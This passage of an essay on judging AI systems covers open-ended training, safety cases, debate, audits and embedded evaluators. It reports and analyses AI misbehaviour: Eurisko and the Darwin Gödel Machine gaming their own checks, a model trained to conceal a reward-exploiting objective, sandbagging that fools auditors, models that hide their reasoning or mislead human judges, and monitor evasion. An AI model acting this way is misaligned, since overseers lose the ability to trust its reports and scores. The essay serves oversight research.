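2. Create new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example with taller stumps or wider gaps.
3. Keep new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring those least like earlier courses.
4. Try walkers on each other's courses and move them where they do better.

POET produced walkers that could cross courses on which training from scratch failed. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground with one knee dragging. Its descendant moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up. When it later returned to flat ground, it did better than the original. More training on the flat course alone would probably have just improved the same shuffling gait.

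Step 3 uses what the researchers call a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate either meets or doesn't. Jonathan Brant and Stanley had tried a simpler version in 2017. They evolved robots and mazes together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The program didn't rank the robots by how close they came to an exit. The robot that had learned half of the route in the earlier maze, where the exit was behind a wall, could therefore survive by solving an easier maze, and its descendants might later solve the harder one.

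This is a good answer to the objection that a fixed goal makes a search discard useful intermediate steps, but only a partial answer to Deutsch's view that a thinker must be free to revise its own aims. People chose the walker's body, the kinds of obstacle and the limits on difficulty, and POET couldn't change any of them. It could widen a gap but could not build a bridge. It also uses a lot of computing power on courses nobody needs, and its success is hard to measure because no common course exists for scoring everything it produces.

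### Systems that revise their own standards

Cao and Yang, who want AI to go further, rank existing systems by how much control each system has over its own evaluation. AlphaEvolve ranks low because people supply its score, and DreamCoder ranks only somewhat higher because people still supply its tasks and evaluator. At the top level, a system would also revise its criteria as it formed new concepts. Cao and Yang think no current general AI system clearly does this.

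They describe intelligence as a series of changes that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ Dₜ(Rₜ, Gₜ)

Here Rₜ is the system's stock of concepts and knowledge at time t, Gₜ is its target, and Dₜ measures the gap between them. Both the target and the measure can change, which fits Deutsch's account of inquiry better than POET does. But Cao and Yang also let a system revise its evaluator, so the easiest way to reduce the sum is to adopt a measure that is always zero. They add a penalty for implausible changes, such as needlessly complicated ones, but the penalty can change over time too. They present the formula as a sketch, so this problem doesn't refute their proposal, but a working design would have to prevent it.

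The problem came up in practice more than 40 years ago. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, invented rules for making discoveries and rated how useful each rule was. One new rule soon had almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. In 2025, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, reported a similar case. They had tried to stop the agent from making up the results of tools it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect made-up results.

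A system can't certify itself by a standard it is free to revise. If it changes the standard and then passes, either the system improved or the standard became easier, and the pass alone isn't enough to tell which. The system may still have excellent reasons for the change, just as a student who finds a mistake in the answer key is right to correct it, and scientists have often had to decide what makes a good experiment while running experiments. But someone has to compare the system before and after the change using a standard it can't alter, or examine the reasons for the change.

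### Which harm each design removes

| Design | Harm it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reserved for verification | Scores inflated by training on the test or choosing between versions | Leaks through repeated retests |
| Private and renewed questions | Memorized answers and tests that are too easy | Training on similar questions, and results that are harder to compare and check |
| Criteria that change with the system | A search misled by a fixed goal | No independent evidence that the system is competent or safe |

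None of these designs deals with evaluation awareness, since a secret new question may still be recognisable as a test. Separation and secrecy also do not help if the examiner is measuring the wrong thing.

The designs can be combined because they apply at different stages. A developer could let tasks and criteria change while building a system, then submit a frozen copy to a private test not used in development. This would answer much of Deutsch's objection to training towards a fixed objective and still give a regulator independent evidence. The developer would adjust the system after a failed test, so the examiner would need new questions for each attempt.

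Those questions may be expensive. ARC-AGI-3 required a game studio and about 500 human testers, and a single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. The model scored almost 100 percent just over five months after the benchmark's launch.

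## Judging by argument, explanation and inspection

Evaluators can't hire a new game studio to build tests every five months. Some now ask developers to argue that a model is safe, and let other people criticize the argument. This is closer than a fixed test to Popper's view that knowledge grows through criticism, because critics can object to any part of the argument, including the tests it relies on.

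### Claims, evidence and rebuttals

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A critic then looks for rebuttals, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

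A developer that wants to use a new model in its own research might claim that the model won't secretly work against the company. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has agreed to examine four supporting claims of this kind at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. For each claim, the table adds evidence a developer could offer and a possible rebuttal.

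| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of what earned a reward | Reviewers saw only some of the training tasks |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | Reports from testers who tried to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion inside the company | Logs with no flagged attempts | The monitors missed some attempts |
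| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials on models trained to misbehave | The model may not write down its reasoning |

The claims support each other, which a list of four pass marks would not show. For example, clean logs are good evidence only if the monitors work. If a model made 20 attempts and the monitors had a 50 percent chance of catching each one independently, the chance of a clean log would be about one in a million. With a 10 percent chance of catching each one, it would be about 12 percent. A critic who shows that the monitors are poor at reading the model's reasoning therefore also weakens the evidence from the logs.

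People can write a safety case without seriously looking for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years.

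### Anthropic's risk report and its critics

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that works much like a safety case, with one section on the risks of automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

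Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about how to describe the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly called the speed-up significant but smaller than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

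METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

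On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A reader who saw only the first figure wouldn't know that it was open to dispute. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

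The public can't follow most of that argument, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to say this, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but other experts still can't check how METR weighed the evidence.

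The process had an earlier trial when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025). Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team. An internal critique helps outside reviewers, who would otherwise have to find the weak points alone. But METR agreed in 2026 that the current risk was low, so its work that year shows little about what would happen if a reviewer wanted to stop a valuable product.

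### Questioning one system or listening to two

A judge can also question the AI system itself, as examiners question people. Tao's proposal that mathematicians be able to give a talk on their results depends on this kind of questioning. But a model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

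Explanations can also make people too trusting. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies in which people often accepted an AI's wrong recommendations and explanations did not reliably correct this. They recommend requiring people to write their own justification for important decisions, which at least makes them notice when they don't have one.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, and each helps the judge by challenging the other. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could supervise systems that knew more than the judge did.

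Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges answered difficult questions about a text they couldn't read. In some sessions, two people who had read it argued for different answers and quoted from it. In others, called consultancies, the judge questioned one reader, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right after 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies.

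Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Language model judges were correct 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging. Greater persuasiveness in a single adviser would be a danger, but in a debate the honest side becomes more persuasive too.

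The task suited debate unusually well because one side could often settle a point by quoting the text, and a program checked that the quotations were real. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question. Debate again beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat the judge model answering alone.

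Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had described a harder problem in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might give a 100-step proof that contains one wrong step, without knowing which step it is. The honest debater can be confident that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the error. The judge then sees a long argument and an opponent who can't refute it. In mathematics, a proof checker would find the error, but most arguments about whether a model is safe have no such checker.

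These debate experiments used people or models from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures may be out of date. The experiments also show only that judges did better with debate on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

### Which research is worth doing

Choosing between research plans is a more realistic test of judgement, since nobody has an answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They built the test as follows:

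1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals in answer to questions, many of which it had worked out from 93 proposals by people.
2. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, working alone.
3. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only where the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs.

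The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. It scored 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two answers to the same question gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

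The human figure also needs care because the final test contains the easier cases. Researchers working alone agreed only 53 percent of the time. Discussing the cases and keeping only confident judgements raised this to 68 percent, and dropping the close calls helped raise it to 77. Some of the early disagreements came from researchers misreading a proposal, which is a good reason to let judges talk before they decide. Others were real disagreements about whether a technique would work.

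A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used few tokens and had no web search. The commenter thought neither had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. A funder would surely spend longer on a plan that might occupy a team for a year.

Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too short to rank the models reliably, but skill at general tasks apparently doesn't guarantee good judgement about research. By contrast, the AI agents that beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing ten failures in small models had a score to aim at for each failure.

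Agreement with experts is itself a proxy, since experts can all be wrong about which research will matter. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead ranks papers by how fast they collect citations. This doesn't require a panel of experts, but it favours fashionable topics and can't be used until a paper has been out for a while. Both measures would have missed Mendel's work on peas, which was largely ignored for decades.

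Similar caution applies wherever developers use a model as a judge to save money. Bavaresco (2025) compared language models with human judges on many tasks and found that the models' reliability varied greatly with the model, the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges. A model that grades grammar well may therefore be a poor judge of a safety argument.

### Auditors and a planted flaw

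Inspecting a model's internals might reveal something that its output never states. To test whether auditors can do this, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a flaw into a model and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first taught the model a list of supposed quirks in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model began exploiting others on the list too. It had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and had learned to conceal that aim.

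The teams knew only that something might be wrong. Three of them could study the model's internal connections and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. One helpful method was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to name. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors wide access than for interpretability alone. The experiment was also very small, with only four teams and one model.

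Anthropic later had AI agents attempt the same audit. A single agent found the root cause in 13 percent of trials under realistic conditions, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 percent. Ten independent audits, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would produce at least one correct report about 75 percent of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it among nine or so wrong ones.

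Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a separate team of auditors couldn't reliably tell which. Behavioural tests failed on models that imitated a weaker model, and methods that looked inside the models gave false alarms. Brief further training on correct answers worked better at bringing out the hidden ability, but it requires permission to alter the model.

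These results are a good reason not to rely on inspection alone, but they don't make the tools useless. In a safety case, the tools could provide evidence against the objection that a model may not write down its reasoning.

### Assessors inside the companies

All of these methods work better if outsiders can see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures. No test of the model alone would reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

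Anthropic began giving METR staff such access in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Assessors can see the material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

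| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
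| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can make redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

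Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, openly describes the restrictions on its work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is an important restriction because Apollo's argument for embedded assessors is mostly about those models.

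Under the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has provisionally agreed to test its monitors, while Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. Using inspection to steer development is sensible, but a developer who has fixed whatever Goodfire's tools found will need another method to verify the result.

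Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. She says these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

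Gyges (2026) also criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had itself disclosed the ties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges is right that METR has no authority independent of Anthropic, but METR's objection to the Risk Report shows that an assessor without such authority can still publicly embarrass the company it assesses. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had never meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight.

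Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If six people spend months inside a company and conclude that the risk is low, nobody else can repeat their work to check it.

### What the judges are judged by

Anyone who judges a model safe has some idea of how safe it needs to be. If they don't state it, they can more easily be lenient, as happened in the Nimrod's safety case, or give different verdicts on similar evidence. Even with a written rubric, the researchers in TASTE barely agreed before they talked to each other.

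A bad answer can also persuade judges, especially if a developer trains a model to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human preferences and gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 points for programs.

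A judge's approval is therefore a measure, and Goodhart's law applies once developers use it to guide their work. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, reports that continued reinforcement learning can lead models to follow a grader's preferences over users' requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems to him very good at finding what an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the experiments. Replacing a score with a critic protects against Goodhart's law only if the developer doesn't train on the critic's verdicts.

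The criterion can stay fixed during a decision and still be open to challenge. Anthropic's report used a factor of 2, which is as definite as a pass mark, but METR could still question how Anthropic had measured the acceleration and whether its wording misled people. Critics can make the same complaints about an ordinary benchmark score, but the developer has no duty to answer them. The main advantage of a safety case is that it requires the developer to answer, so a bad criterion can be found before anyone relies on the verdict.

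The drawback is that a developer can challenge the criterion too, and has more staff and more to lose. It would help if a regulator let anyone propose a stricter reading of a threshold while a decision is pending, but accepted a looser one only for later models. This would sometimes hold back a safe model because of a badly chosen rule, so it makes sense only for severe and irreversible dangers.

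A loose criterion can be informative even without a formula. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard the group expects of an employee. None of the models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An employer would probably learn more from this result than from the index. But another employer might have set a different standard, so the verdict is harder to compare across companies than a benchmark score.

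Evaluators also use fixed external tests to check how good their judges are. Marks and colleagues knew which flaw they had planted, and the debate researchers had an answer key. Baig and colleagues had no answer key, so they used experts' preferences. Such tests are a good way to find judges who are easily fooled, and a regulator could require auditors to pass one before it relies on them. But an auditor who finds planted flaws may still miss other kinds that nobody thought to include in the test.
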